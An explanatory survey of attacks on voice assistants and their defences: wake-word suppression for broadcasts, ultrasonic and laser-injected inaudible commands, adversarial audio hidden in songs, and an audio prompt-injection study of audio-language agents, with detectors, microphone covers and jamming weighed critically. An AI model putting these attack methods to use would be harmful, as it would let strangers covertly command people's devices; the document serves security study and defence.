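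The difficulty is getting the mark across a room. Usually the mark is a faint pattern of noise, and a detector that knows the pattern multiplies it by the received sound, frequency by frequency, and adds up the results. In a room, however, echoes strengthen some frequencies, weaken others and reverse the sign of others. If the pattern has strength w(k) at frequency k and the room multiplies that frequency by α(k), the mark contributes a total proportional to

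Σ α(k) · w(k)²

and the positive and negative terms can cancel out.

Tai and Mansour (2019), in *Audio Watermarking over the Air with Modulated Self-Correlation*, avoided this by repeating the same pattern in successive blocks of sound and comparing the blocks with one another. The room distorts neighbouring blocks in nearly the same way, so the mark now contributes a total proportional to

Σ α(k)² · w(k)²

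in which every term is positive. Take four frequencies with a pattern strength of 1 and room factors of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The usual detector gets a total of 0 and misses the mark, while the new one gets 2.5.

Repeating the pattern causes a problem because a steady drumbeat or a held chord also repeats. The encoder therefore flips some copies of the pattern upside down in a secret random order, and the detector uses the same order to flip them back before comparing them. The copies then reinforce one another, and the repetitions in the music largely cancel out.

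The two Amazon researchers inserted about 600 watermarks into 41 minutes of audio and added echoes measured under 12 room conditions. Detection was almost perfect when the mark lasted longer than 0.8 seconds, and ten expert listeners could not tell marked sound from the original. Amazon Science also reports almost perfect detection with about two seconds of marked sound and more than 20 feet (6 metres) between loudspeaker and microphone. These results concern watermarks in general, and in 2019 the Alexa team was still working on marking the name "Alexa" in broadcasts. In its current advertiser guide, Amazon asks for files to fingerprint.

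A watermark works only if the maker of the recording adds it. Amazon can mark its own commercials, and a friendly advertiser might agree to do the same. But Burger King wanted its ad to trigger Google's speakers, so it would have had no reason to add a watermark.

### Cutting frequencies out of the wake word

A company can also edit its recording so that a detector no longer recognises the wake word. Stone reports that a Reddit user examined Alexa commercials around 2017 and found the sound unusually weak between 3,000 and 6,000 Hz. The user then filtered that range out of a recording of "Alexa", and an Echo next to the loudspeakers did not wake. The user suspected that the gap was a signal for the Echo to ignore the word, but the result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the detector needs those frequencies to recognise "Alexa".

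Apple appears to have done something similar at its developer conference in June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Cut Frequencies in WWDC Keynote to Prevent Siri Activations* (2026) describes images of the keynote's sound spectrum, with gaps at 3, 4, 5 and 6 kHz whenever somebody said "Siri". Several viewers said their devices woke anyway. The edit needs no fingerprints, servers or software updates, but the detector may still recognize the word from the remaining frequencies.

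### What Google and Apple have published

Neither company has described its defences against broadcasts in as much detail as Amazon, and both declined to discuss them with Popular Science in 2019. Google's *Hotword suppression*, a patent based on a May 2018 application, covers a watermark for commercials. The maker of the commercial adds the mark, perhaps every 200 milliseconds, and the listening device stops processing the sound if its small neural network detects the mark. In the patent's example, an actor in a commercial asks, "Ok computer, what's in a nugget?" Burger King had aired a commercial in which an actor asked about the Whopper a little over a year before the application.

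A patent does not show that a company uses the invention, and users' complaints suggest that Google did not have a complete solution for some years. PiunikaWeb (2021), a small technology site, collected social media complaints that Google's own commercials were waking Google Home and Nest speakers. Google told users in September 2021 that it was working on the problem, and was still saying so in July 2022. The complaints do not show how common the fault was. In June 2026, Android Authority (2026) reported Google's announcement that Gemini for Home had become better at filtering out accidental triggers. This may not stop a commercial that contains the real wake phrase from waking a device.

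Apple's published work on its wake phrase focuses on four problems: telling a device's main user from other people, rejecting background noise, rejecting similar-sounding phrases, and supporting the shorter wake word "Siri" in many languages. Of these, only recognizing the main user would help when a presenter actually says "Siri".

### Sounds aimed at one home

Fingerprints and watermarks suit mass broadcasts because a broadcast is one recording that reaches many homes, often from a company that doesn't want to annoy its customers. A person who plays a command through one household's window gives Amazon no file in advance and adds no watermark. Amazon's servers receive the command from only one customer, so they find no matching requests that would identify it as a broadcast. A fingerprint would help only if the person used a recording that Amazon had already stored.

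*Wake guard* (Lopez-Toledo, 2022) proposes using watermarks inside the home to deal with part of this problem. The household's own loudspeakers add a high-frequency mark to everything they play, and its smart speakers ignore any sound that carries the mark. This could stop an attacker who takes control of one of those loudspeakers over the internet, as long as the loudspeaker keeps adding the mark. It would not stop someone who brings another loudspeaker to the window, because that loudspeaker would not add the mark.

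## Commands carried by ultrasound

People indoors may hear a command that someone plays through a window with an ordinary loudspeaker. They cannot hear one carried by ultrasound, and small imperfections in the hardware let it past the microphone's filter.

### How ultrasound becomes audible speech inside a microphone

An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal that is an exact scaled copy of the sound. If s is the sound wave and A is the amplification, the output is A·s, and it contains only the frequencies that went in. Real membranes and amplifiers come close to this, but a more accurate description includes a small squared term:

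output ≈ A·s + B·s²

B is much smaller than A, so the squared term hardly matters for ordinary speech. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) explains that the term becomes noticeable when the sound is both loud and very high in frequency.

Squaring creates frequencies that the original sound did not contain. Suppose two equally loud tones, at 30 and 31 kHz, reach the microphone together. If the two waves are cos a and cos b, then

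(cos a + cos b)² = 1 + ½ cos 2a + ½ cos 2b + cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)

The first term is a constant. The next three are tones at 60, 62 and 61 kHz. The last is a tone at 1 kHz, the difference between the two original frequencies, which is well within the range of speech. The microphone's filter then removes everything above about 20 kHz, including the two original tones, and leaves the 1 kHz tone, which nobody played or could have heard in the room.

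The same result follows without trigonometry. Two tones that differ by 1 kHz drift in and out of step 1,000 times a second, so their combined wave strengthens and weakens at that rate. The wave swings equally far above and below zero, so its average stays at zero however strong it becomes. Its square is never negative, so the average of the square rises and falls with the wave's strength. A wave swinging between +1 and −1 has an average square of 0.5, and one between +2 and −2 has an average square of 2. The average square of the combined wave therefore rises and falls 1,000 times a second, which is the 1 kHz tone.

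The membrane and the amplifier square the signal before it reaches the filter. This produces a new electrical tone at an ordinary speech frequency, which the filter is designed to let through.

Speech is a mixture of many tones, so a suitable mixture of ultrasonic tones can leave a whole sentence in the recording. Zhang and colleagues compared the distortion from ultrasound with that from an ordinary loudspeaker, using a synthetic voice saying "Hey". They used a standard measure on which speech recognisers usually tolerate values below 8. The word scored 3.1 when the loudspeaker played it and 7.6, just within that limit, when ultrasound carried it.

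Distance is the main obstacle. The squared term produced in the microphone is so small that the ultrasound has to be strong when it arrives. But loudspeakers have the same imperfection as microphones, so if the ultrasound is too strong, the loudspeaker itself makes the command audible to people nearby. Early experimenters avoided this by keeping the power low, which limited them to short distances.

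### What DolphinAttack showed

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China tested 16 device models running a total of seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. They counted a test as a success only if the system recognised every word correctly.

The researchers ran two kinds of test. In one, they woke the assistant by hand and then sent the command by ultrasound. In the other, they sent the wake word by ultrasound, without touching the device. For some of the devices, the table gives the greatest distance at which each worked.

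| Device | Ultrasound woke the assistant | Ultrasound gave a command to an assistant already awake |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| Lenovo ThinkPad laptop | 8 cm | 58 cm |
| iPhone 5s | 10 cm | 7.5 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | No success |
| Audi Q3 car | No test | 10 cm |

Siri accepted ultrasonic commands from up to 175 cm away on the iPhone 4s but only 7.5 cm away on the iPhone 5s. Two iPhone SEs with the same specification gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the microphone and its circuits. Software also made some difference, as Siri and Google's voice search worked at different distances on the same iPhone.

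The commands included calling a number, starting a FaceTime video call, opening a website and switching on airplane mode, which cuts a phone off from its networks. The researchers also changed the navigation in the Audi, but they had to turn on voice control by hand first, as they did on the MacBook. On the Echo and most of the phones, ultrasound could wake the assistant and give it a command, although with Siri the wake phrase also had to pass the check on the owner's voice.

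The Echo test used the command "Open the back door" and counted an attempt as successful if Alexa transcribed those words; no real door was involved. An attacker who got a phone to place a voice or video call could listen in on the room, but the phone would also light up, and the assistant might answer aloud.

The test conditions also helped the attacks succeed. Every device except the car was tested in a laboratory about as noisy as an office, with its microphone facing the source of the ultrasound. On devices with several microphones, the researchers used the one that responded best. They then tested an Apple Watch again while playing recorded noise to simulate other places. "Hey Siri" worked every time against office and café noise and 90% of the time against street noise. The success rate for "Turn on airplane mode" fell from 100% with office noise to 80% with café noise and 30% with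 street noise, probably because a longer command gives more chances for a word to be misrecognized.

A portable version, closer to what somebody might carry past a victim, reached 27 cm. In 2017, then, somebody at the next desk or a device hidden near an Echo could realistically have sent an ultrasonic command, but the range was too short to control a stranger's house from the street.

### Longer distances, table tops and light

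Roy and colleagues extended the range by keeping the sound that leaks from the loudspeakers too quiet for people to hear. In tests with 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to phones, half of the attempts to wake the Echo succeeded at 24 feet (7.3 metres), and the best phone responded at 30 feet (9.1 metres). The method worked from outside a house through open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed, because walls and glass weaken ultrasound.

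Later researchers increased the range, and *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) reports that an extended version of DolphinAttack worked at 19.8 metres. That experiment needed bulky equipment, but *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes a long-range system that fits in a travel bag.

Ultrasound also travels through solids, so a hidden source under a table can reach a phone lying on top. The 2020 study *SurfingAttack* demonstrated this, and *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improved on it by correcting for the way a solid distorts speech. On six phones, SUAD's median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8%, against 74% at most for SurfingAttack. At least half of its commands worked at distances of 113 to 158 cm, depending on the table's material. Objects on the table made little difference, although they blocked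 ultrasound travelling through the air.

Ordinary loudspeakers can also send these commands. In 2023 Xia, Chen and Xu sent commands using sound at the upper edge of human hearing, which such loudspeakers can produce. Ning and colleagues report that this worked more than 80% of the time at 3.8 metres. This makes it more plausible that, as the DolphinAttack paper suggested, a web video could carry hidden commands to assistants near the viewer.

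Light Commands, the 2020 laser study, used light instead of sound. Microphones also respond to light, so a laser beam whose brightness follows the sound wave of a spoken command can produce the same electrical signal as speech. Liu and colleagues put the attack's range at up to 110 metres, but the beam needs an unobstructed path to the microphone. Other researchers have used magnetic fields, which work only within about 6 cm.

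All of these results come from researchers testing their own equipment, and none of the studies describes a real victim. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack, because an owner who found an odd request in an assistant's history would be more likely to blame a child, a television or a device error than ultrasound.

### Traces left in the recording

One kind of defence checks a recorded voice for signs that it arrived as ultrasound. It needs no new hardware, but it works only if the recording differs detectably from one of ordinary speech.

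Zhang and colleagues noticed that speech recovered from ultrasound differed from ordinary recordings at frequencies between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They had 12 synthetic voices say "Hey Siri" and recorded each voice twice, once from audible sound and once from ultrasound. They trained a simple classifier on ten of the recordings to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the other 14, seven of each kind. It classified all 14 correctly.

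This shows that a difference exists, but the test was too small to show how reliable the detector is. A detector that caught only two attacks in three would still catch all seven in about one test in 17. The recordings also used only one phrase, and the researchers did not try to disguise the ultrasonic ones.

Roy and colleagues based their detector on the squared term itself. If v is the spoken command, the microphone ends up recording something proportional to

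1 + 2v + v²

The 2v term is the command, and the v² term is a by-product that an ordinary recording of a person would not contain. Squaring the voice creates tones at the differences between its frequencies, so parts of a voice at 200 and 210 Hz leave a faint trace at 10 Hz. Human speech has almost no energy below 50 Hz, so a trace there is suspicious.

Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce energy below 50 Hz, so its presence alone is not enough evidence. The researchers also checked whether this energy rose and fell in time with the voice, as it would if the voice had produced it. Their third measurement was whether the peaks of the recorded wave were shifted towards the positive side, because v² is never negative and pushes them that way. Their detector combined all three measurements.

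This makes it hard for an attacker to hide. Adding low-frequency noise can conceal the link with the voice, but it also raises the energy below 50 Hz. Roy and colleagues tested about 4,000 altered commands while designing the detector and four kinds of added noise in the final evaluation. These attempts did not substantially reduce its accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that they could not prove that no other disguise would work.

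The test of the detector used five hours of human commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones. The detector caught 99% of the attacks (its recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (its precision). In very loud noise it still caught nearly all the attacks but raised more false alarms.

The 98% would not hold in a home, because more than half of the test recordings were attacks and a household may never experience one. If the test mixed attacks and genuine commands in the same proportions as the recordings, the reported figures mean that the detector wrongly flagged almost 3% of genuine commands. A family that makes 20 requests a day would then have one refused about every other day, and nearly every alarm would be false.

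Differences between microphones can also make the detector fail on some phones. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) found that the third sign, the lopsided wave, worked on a Samsung phone but not on an iPhone 4s or an iPhone SE. Ning and colleagues recorded one ultrasonic command 30 times on each of several newer phones, and the detector mistook it for a genuine command on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. They tested only that command and were promoting a rival defence, but the *EarArray* finding supports their result. A manufacturer that knows its own microphones could adjust the detector for each model, which an outside developer could not easily do. *EarArray* also cites a 2019 study by He and colleagues as showing that an attacker can conceal all three signs.

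### Comparing several microphones

*EarArray* comes from the same Zhejiang laboratory as DolphinAttack. The researchers compared how loud the voice was at different microphones on the same device, and no longer looked for faults in the recording.

A smart speaker blocks high-pitched sound more than low-pitched sound. A 500 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 70 cm, much larger than the device, so it bends around the device and reaches the far side almost as strongly as the near side. At 25 kHz the wavelength is about 1.4 cm, and the device blocks most of the sound. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster than audible sound. An ultrasonic command therefore leaves a strong copy of the voice at the microphone facing the source and a weak copy at the back, even though each copy sounds like ordinary speech.

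The researchers built a cylinder about the size of a smart speaker, with one microphone on top and four around the side. They collected 500 recordings of commands from 25 volunteers and played commands both audibly and by ultrasound. The system told the two apart with 99% accuracy. It was also 97.89% accurate at identifying which of four directions the ultrasound came from, which might help an owner find a hidden source. A flat, phone-sized version with three microphones was more than 96.8% accurate.

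They also considered attackers who knew how the system worked. Hiding the source behind an obstacle or reflecting the sound off walls barely helped the attackers, and accuracy stayed above 97%. Playing two sources at once worked better because each filled in the other's shadow, and in the worst arrangement the system caught only 85.7% of the attacks. Roy and colleagues had tried a similar comparison between microphones three years earlier and abandoned it, partly because two sources could fool it.

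*EarArray* presents the method as software that manufacturers could install on existing devices with at least three microphones. That is more plausible for phones than for smart speakers. The phones listed in the study have microphones on different sides, but the smart speakers have all of theirs on top, where the shadows are weaker. The cylinder did not have this layout, so its 99% result may not carry over to an Echo. The researchers built their own hardware because commercial devices do not give outsiders separate recordings from each microphone. They suggested that manufacturers place the microphones to face different directions.

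### Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound, since the squared term then has no ultrasound to act on. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in 2017 and cited the iPhone 6 Plus as already resisting ultrasonic commands well. They also proposed a circuit placed before the filter, which would detect incoming ultrasound, work out the command hidden in it and subtract that command from the signal. They built neither the microphone nor the circuit. Roy and colleagues considered the problem fairly easy for anyone able to change the hardware, because one extra microphone for ultrasound could detect the attack as it arrived.

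Such changes would help only buyers of new devices. Microphones are usually sealed, so owners cannot add a filter inside one, and an external filter would need its own sensor and power supply.

MetaGuardian is a small 3D-printed resin cover designed to protect devices that people already own. It fits over the microphone and needs no electricity or software. It contains three narrow cavities, each of which absorbs sound near one pitch, much as a bottle sounds one note when somebody blows across its neck. Blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 cavities working separately, but Ning and colleagues found that cavities placed very close together affect one another and absorb a wider range, so three were enough. In computer simulations, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. Another channel in the cover disturbs disguised audible commands, and the opaque resin blocks lasers.

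Ning and colleagues fitted the cover to five phones and four smart speakers, and tried three published attack methods on each: DolphinAttack, the method of Roy and colleagues, and the 2023 method that uses ordinary loudspeakers. Every attack failed at the greatest distance reported for its method, and more than 93% failed at half a metre. The devices still recognised all the ordinary commands in a test with synthetic voices and 20 volunteers.

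The cover's perfect score at long range is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted every failed attack as a success for the cover. The method of Roy and colleagues works only about half the time at its greatest distance, so many of those attacks would have failed anyway. The half-metre result is more informative. The researchers also shone a laser pointer at the cover and measured the light behind it. No light got through, but they did not test actual laser commands on a phone.

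The cover has to fit each device's shape and microphone position, and a smart speaker with several microphones needs several covers. It may also interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as sensing how close somebody is or recognising gestures. In an earlier version of the paper, Ning and colleagues called such designs "often bulky, heavy, and unattractive".

They did not test the cover against an attacker who had adapted to it. The earlier version described the fixed design as ineffective against attacks that change frequency. The later version describes this gap more gently, as a subject for future work. They also did not test commands that travel through a table, where the vibration may reach the phone by a different route.

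### Jamming the hidden command

Liu and colleagues proposed a defence in which the phone continuously plays a quiet high-pitched signal through its loudspeaker. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the same squared term that the attack uses mixes the two sounds in the microphone. This produces low-frequency interference on top of the command, so the speech recogniser gets the words wrong. When only a person is speaking, no strong ultrasonic tone is present to bring the phone's signal down to speech frequencies, and speech recognition works as usual.

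They tested this against their own attack through a table, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack, all from 50 cm. It blocked more than 98% of each, even when they changed the attack's frequency or timing. They also played genuine wake phrases 100 times during attacks, and the assistant responded normally. This is an advantage over detectors that switch off the assistant or its microphone when they detect an attack, because somebody could trigger them repeatedly to make the assistant useless. Liu and colleagues also object that a detector may raise the alarm after the assistant has already acted, but a manufacturer could avoid this by running the detector before the speech recogniser.

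The phone has to emit the signal all the time. Liu and colleagues expect this to use little power because the loudspeaker is so close to the microphone, but they report no measurements of battery life. They also call the 18 kHz signal inaudible, but in 2017 Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them. *EarArray* raised a broader objection to an earlier defence that constantly emitted ultrasound, citing research that links exposure to hearing loss, nausea and headaches, and warning that it could drive away pets. A phone's quiet signal may be too weak to have these effects, but that would need testing before the defence was widely used, because many people sleep near their phones.

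The tests against different frequencies and timings show that the jamming does not depend on knowing the exact details of an attack in advance. These tests did not include an attacker who knew about the jamming signal and designed an attack to overcome it.

### What manufacturers have changed

Manufacturers have had plenty of warning, since the BBC, Wired and MIT Technology Review all covered DolphinAttack, according to the Zhejiang laboratory's page on the attack. The studies of these defences do not describe any manufacturer's fix for ultrasound, but companies rarely publish details of their microphones and could have made changes without announcing them. The iPhone 6 Plus was difficult to control with ultrasound in the 2017 study, although nothing there suggests that Apple intended this.

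Tests show that newer devices are still vulnerable, despite any changes. Ning and colleagues list the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro, the HomePod mini and the fifth-generation Echo Dot among the devices on which all three published ultrasonic methods work. Liu and colleagues woke the assistants on a Samsung Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6 through a table.

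## Sounds that a machine hears as words and people do not

Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone, whereas adversarial audio exploits the speech recogniser, which processes the signal later. People take adversarial audio for noise or music, and an ordinary loudspeaker can play it.

### Why recognisers and people disagree

A typical recogniser cuts sound into slices of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each to a few numbers, called features, which describe how the energy is spread between low and high pitches. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, studied Sphinx, an open-source recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University. With each slice, Sphinx takes in 160 new measurements of the sound wave but computes only 13 basic features, so many different sounds produce the same features.

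A recogniser that adds together the energy in two neighbouring bands of pitch cannot distinguish energies of 4 and 6 from energies of 1 and 9, because both add up to 10. A person might hear the difference. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) explains that this design imitates the ear, which also blurs neighbouring pitches. The imitation is only approximate, and people rely on cues that a recogniser may ignore. The recogniser Sphinx, for example, accepts speech sounds much shorter than any person would pronounce, and people find such speech very hard to follow.

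The second reason is that a recogniser learns from recordings of people talking. Its training gives it little guidance about strange sounds that nobody would utter, but it still looks for the words that fit them best. Small changes can then have a large effect because a recording contains so many measurements. Imagine a recogniser that scores a phrase by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. If every measurement changes by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

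ε · Σ |w(i)|

where w(i) is the weight on measurement i. One second of sound contains 16,000 measurements at a common recording rate. With an average weight of 0.01, changing each measurement by 1 raises the score by 160, though the measurements themselves can run as high as 32,767.

Real recognisers are more complicated than a weighted sum. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, found that a single push of this kind could make a recogniser mistranscribe a phrase, but that making it output a phrase of their choice took a much longer search.

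### From noise to music

"Cocaine Noodles", a paper by Vaidya and colleagues, is named after a phrase that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google". The researchers also altered recordings of real commands, such as calling a number or opening a website, to remove detail that people use but the recogniser does not. Every altered command they selected worked on a Samsung phone 30 cm from the loudspeakers, but two of the researchers had hand-picked the set after each listening to about 500 candidates.

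More than 95% of paid online listeners correctly transcribed the original "OK Google", but most could not make out the altered version. Their guesses included "cookie coo coo", "People hall" and "Seek approval". Longer commands and familiar names such as Facebook were easier to guess.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the method in 2016 with background noise and an updated Google recogniser, on a Samsung phone and an iPhone about three metres from the loudspeakers. The results varied widely between commands:

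| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, altered version | Listeners, normal version | Listeners, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

People understood the altered version of "Call 911" better than the normal one. The researchers had thought it unintelligible, but their judgment was unreliable because they already knew what it said.

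They then attacked Sphinx knowing exactly how it worked, and the resulting commands were much harder for people to understand. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 plays over the air, while only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners captured the meaning. Most listeners did not think the sound was speech. However, the microphone was half a metre from the loudspeaker in a room with almost no background noise, and the researchers had used 32 hours of computing to fit the sound to that loudspeaker.

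These commands sounded like noise, which people nearby might notice. Carlini and Wagner instead made slight changes to existing recordings. They took 100 recordings of speech and chose ten incorrect phrases for each. DeepSpeech, an open-source neural network recogniser, transcribed the altered recording as exactly the chosen phrase in all 1,000 cases. On average, the loudest point of the alteration was 31 decibels below the loudest point of the recording, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They could also make DeepSpeech recognise classical music as speech, or speech as silence.

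The altered recordings worked only as files and lost their effect when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner said this limited the threat the recordings posed in the real world.

Later in 2018, in *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues hid commands in songs to attack Kaldi, another open-source recogniser. When they supplied the songs as files, Kaldi recognised every word of the commands in more than 200 of them. They also played songs through three kinds of loudspeaker, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away and gave the recordings to Kaldi, which recognised 60% to 96% of the words in a command, depending on the loudspeaker and the command.

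The songs needed much more alteration to work when played aloud across a room than as files. The alteration had less than 4% of the song's power in the files and roughly 70% in the versions for playing aloud. None of the 204 listeners identified a word of any command, but about 65% noticed something abnormal in the versions for playing aloud, compared with 15% to 28% for the files. Many blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song sounded like a radio, and only about 2% blamed the song itself.

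Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) were the first to show, in *Devil's Whisper*, that commands hidden in songs could control commercial assistants. They had no inside knowledge of the recognisers, so they sent about 1,500 requests to each company's public transcription service to learn how its recogniser behaved. Their songs worked for 39 of 40 commands across Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and an Amazon Echo. The paper's reported success rate of 98% (49 of 50) includes a simulated IBM device.

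This figure counts a command as successful if the device obeyed at least twice in 30 plays. By a stricter measure, 38 of the 50 commands worked on more than a third of plays. Most of the reported distances were also short. An Echo obeyed from two metres and Cortana from 50 cm, but the loudspeaker was only 5 to 15 cm away in a comparison with simpler methods.

The researchers compared songs containing hidden commands with an easier method, mixing a normal spoken command quietly into music. When they made the two methods about equally successful, 43% of listeners understood more than half the words of the simple mix at first hearing, while nobody understood that much of the hidden commands. Two-thirds of listeners still heard noise in the altered songs, though, and fewer than one in five thought they were normal music.

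These studies mostly asked whether listeners could identify the words without a hint, which is hard. A listener who fails might still recognise the command if told what it might be, or might notice that the music sounds odd.

### Music that stops Alexa waking

A sound can also keep an assistant from recognising genuine speech. Li, Qu and colleagues composed background music that interfered with wake-word detection (*Adversarial Music*, 2019). They developed it using their own imitation of Alexa's detector, built from published descriptions, then played it near a real Alexa device. The device's F1 score for wake-word detection fell from 92.5% to 11.0%.

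F1 combines precision (here, how many activations were genuine) and recall (how many wake words caused an activation):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the device never woke by mistake, these scores would mean that it responded to about 86 of every 100 wake words before the music and about 6 with it. Blocking a word seems to be easier than inserting one. Carlini and Wagner likewise found that they needed smaller changes to make speech register as silence than as a chosen phrase. An assistant that fails to wake is less dangerous than one that obeys a stranger, but that failure would matter to somebody who relies on voice control to call for help.

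### How practical the attacks are

The most successful attacks depended on complete knowledge of the recogniser. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports 35% success on DeepSpeech without that knowledge, compared with 100% with it, even though the phrases were only two words long.

Sounds made for one recogniser often fail on another. Yuan and colleagues tried their songs on products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech company. "Open the door" and "Good night" always worked, but "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on the company's transcription service and zero on its phone app. None of the songs worked on DeepSpeech. When Chen and colleagues tested *CommanderSong* samples on commercial assistants in 2019, no device carried out a command.

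Manufacturers also keep changing their software. In January 2019, Chen and colleagues found that Siri accepted seven of their hidden commands, but these had stopped working by July. Speech simply mixed with music mostly failed too, with one success in eight. They suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it, in which case Apple may have blocked the attack unintentionally.

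*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives the sceptics their most direct support. It tested six attack techniques on commercial systems, including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found the systems more resistant than earlier work had suggested. Attacks that relied on full knowledge of one model did not work against systems whose workings were secret. An outsider can try to learn how a system behaves by sending it recordings, but this usually takes at least 1,000 requests, and companies limit how many one user can send. Apple and Samsung did not offer a public transcription service for Siri or Bixby, so attackers could not use the method that Chen and colleagues had used on the other assistants.

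Wang and colleagues list 30 published attacks on speech recognisers and mark about a third as unable to work over the air. An attacker who hides a command in a song also has to wait for the victim to play the song close enough to the device.

Several teams have successfully attacked commercial systems without knowing how they worked, including Carlini and colleagues with Google's recogniser in 2016 and Chen and colleagues with four assistants in 2019. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, made speech unintelligible in four ways and succeeded against 12 models, seven of them proprietary, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They exploited signal processing that many products apply before the model, so keeping the model secret gave less protection. A simpler method needs no knowledge of the signal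 processing either. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) found made-up words that sometimes triggered commands, though none of the listeners heard a command in them.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. An unreliable command is of little use to somebody who can play it only once, but a song can play many times. If a command works on one play in 15, the lowest rate that Chen and colleagues counted as a success, ten independent plays would have about an even chance of working at least once. In a real home the plays would not be independent, because a device that is too far away for the first play will probably be too far away for the tenth. But a video with a million viewers can cause trouble even if only a small fraction of their devices are suitably placed.

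The success rates from 2015 to 2020 are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. No known study repeats these tests on the 2025 or 2026 versions of Siri, Alexa or Google's assistant. In 2025, Ning and colleagues also tested their microphone cover against five published adversarial attacks, including *CommanderSong*. All five failed at the distances earlier studies had reported, but that does not show how many would have worked without the cover.

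Keeping models secret may protect voice agents less than it protected older assistants, because many companies now publish their audio language models or closely related ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used published models to prepare recordings that also worked on commercial agents (*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*).

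### Distorting the sound and comparing transcripts

Adding a little noise to a recording or lowering its sound quality often destroys a hidden command but leaves ordinary speech recognisable. Carlini and colleagues used this in 2016 by randomly discarding some of a recording's measurements before recognition. When they discarded 8%, the share of hidden commands that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly fell from 41.7% to 26.6%, and normal speech was barely affected. Discarding 20% reduced the share to 7.5%, but accuracy on normal speech fell by about 14%, which would annoy the device's owner.

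Comparing transcripts offers a better trade-off. The device transcribes both the original sound and a distorted copy, then checks whether the two transcripts agree. It can still act on the better transcript, the one from the original sound, so normal speech only has to stay clear enough after distortion to pass the comparison.

Yuan and colleagues tested two distortions for exposing songs that contain hidden commands. Adding noise exposed the songs supplied as files, but not those designed for playing aloud, which had been built to withstand noise. Lowering the sampling rate to 70% of the original worked better. The hidden command survived in none of the files and in 8% of the songs for playing aloud, while the recogniser still got 91% of normal commands right. But if a device rejected every command that it recognised differently after the distortion, it would refuse about 9% of genuine requests,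 or nearly two a day in a household that makes 20.

WaveGuard, a detector published in 2021, transcribes a recording before and after distorting it, and raises an alarm only if the transcripts differ by more than a set threshold, measured in characters. If "turn on the lights" becomes "turn on the light", one character in 18 has changed, and the request can go ahead. If "open the front door", hidden in a song, becomes a line of lyrics, almost every character has changed, which triggers the alarm. WaveGuard reliably detected samples from four published attacks. Its developers also tested it against attackers who knew everything about the recogniser and the defence, and reported that it remained effective when the distortion rebuilt the sound from features modelled on human hearing.

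Attackers can prepare for simpler distortions. Carlini and Wagner made recordings that survived random noise by allowing the alteration to be about 10 decibels louder, roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required about 15 decibels, or more than five times the amplitude. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the sampling rate stopped most or all of their attack recordings, but warned that an attacker who knew the rate could design around it. Such a defence may still help if it forces the attacker to make the alteration loud enough for people to notice.

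### Comparing recognisers and training on altered sounds

A device could also send the same sound to two different recognisers and refuse the request if their transcripts differ. Ning and colleagues describe a detector, MVP-EARS, that looks for such mismatches. The method works because, as the sceptics point out, a hidden command made for one recogniser often fails on another. Genuine requests can also produce mismatches, particularly when one recogniser handles the speaker's accent badly, and running two recognisers takes more computation than running one.

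*CommanderSong* gives evidence against relying on this defence. After its songs had failed on DeepSpeech, Yuan and colleagues altered ten of them with Carlini and Wagner's method until DeepSpeech also transcribed the commands, while Kaldi still recognised them. An attacker with full knowledge of both recognisers could therefore fool them with one sound, at least when it was supplied as a file. Keeping the second recogniser secret would make this harder.

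Adversarial training instead changes the recogniser. Developers make altered recordings, label them with the words people hear and add them to the training data, so that the recogniser learns to ignore the alterations. They have to repeat this throughout training, because attackers can adapt their alterations to each new version of the recogniser. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner knew of no defence against adversarial examples that anyone had tested on sound rather than images.

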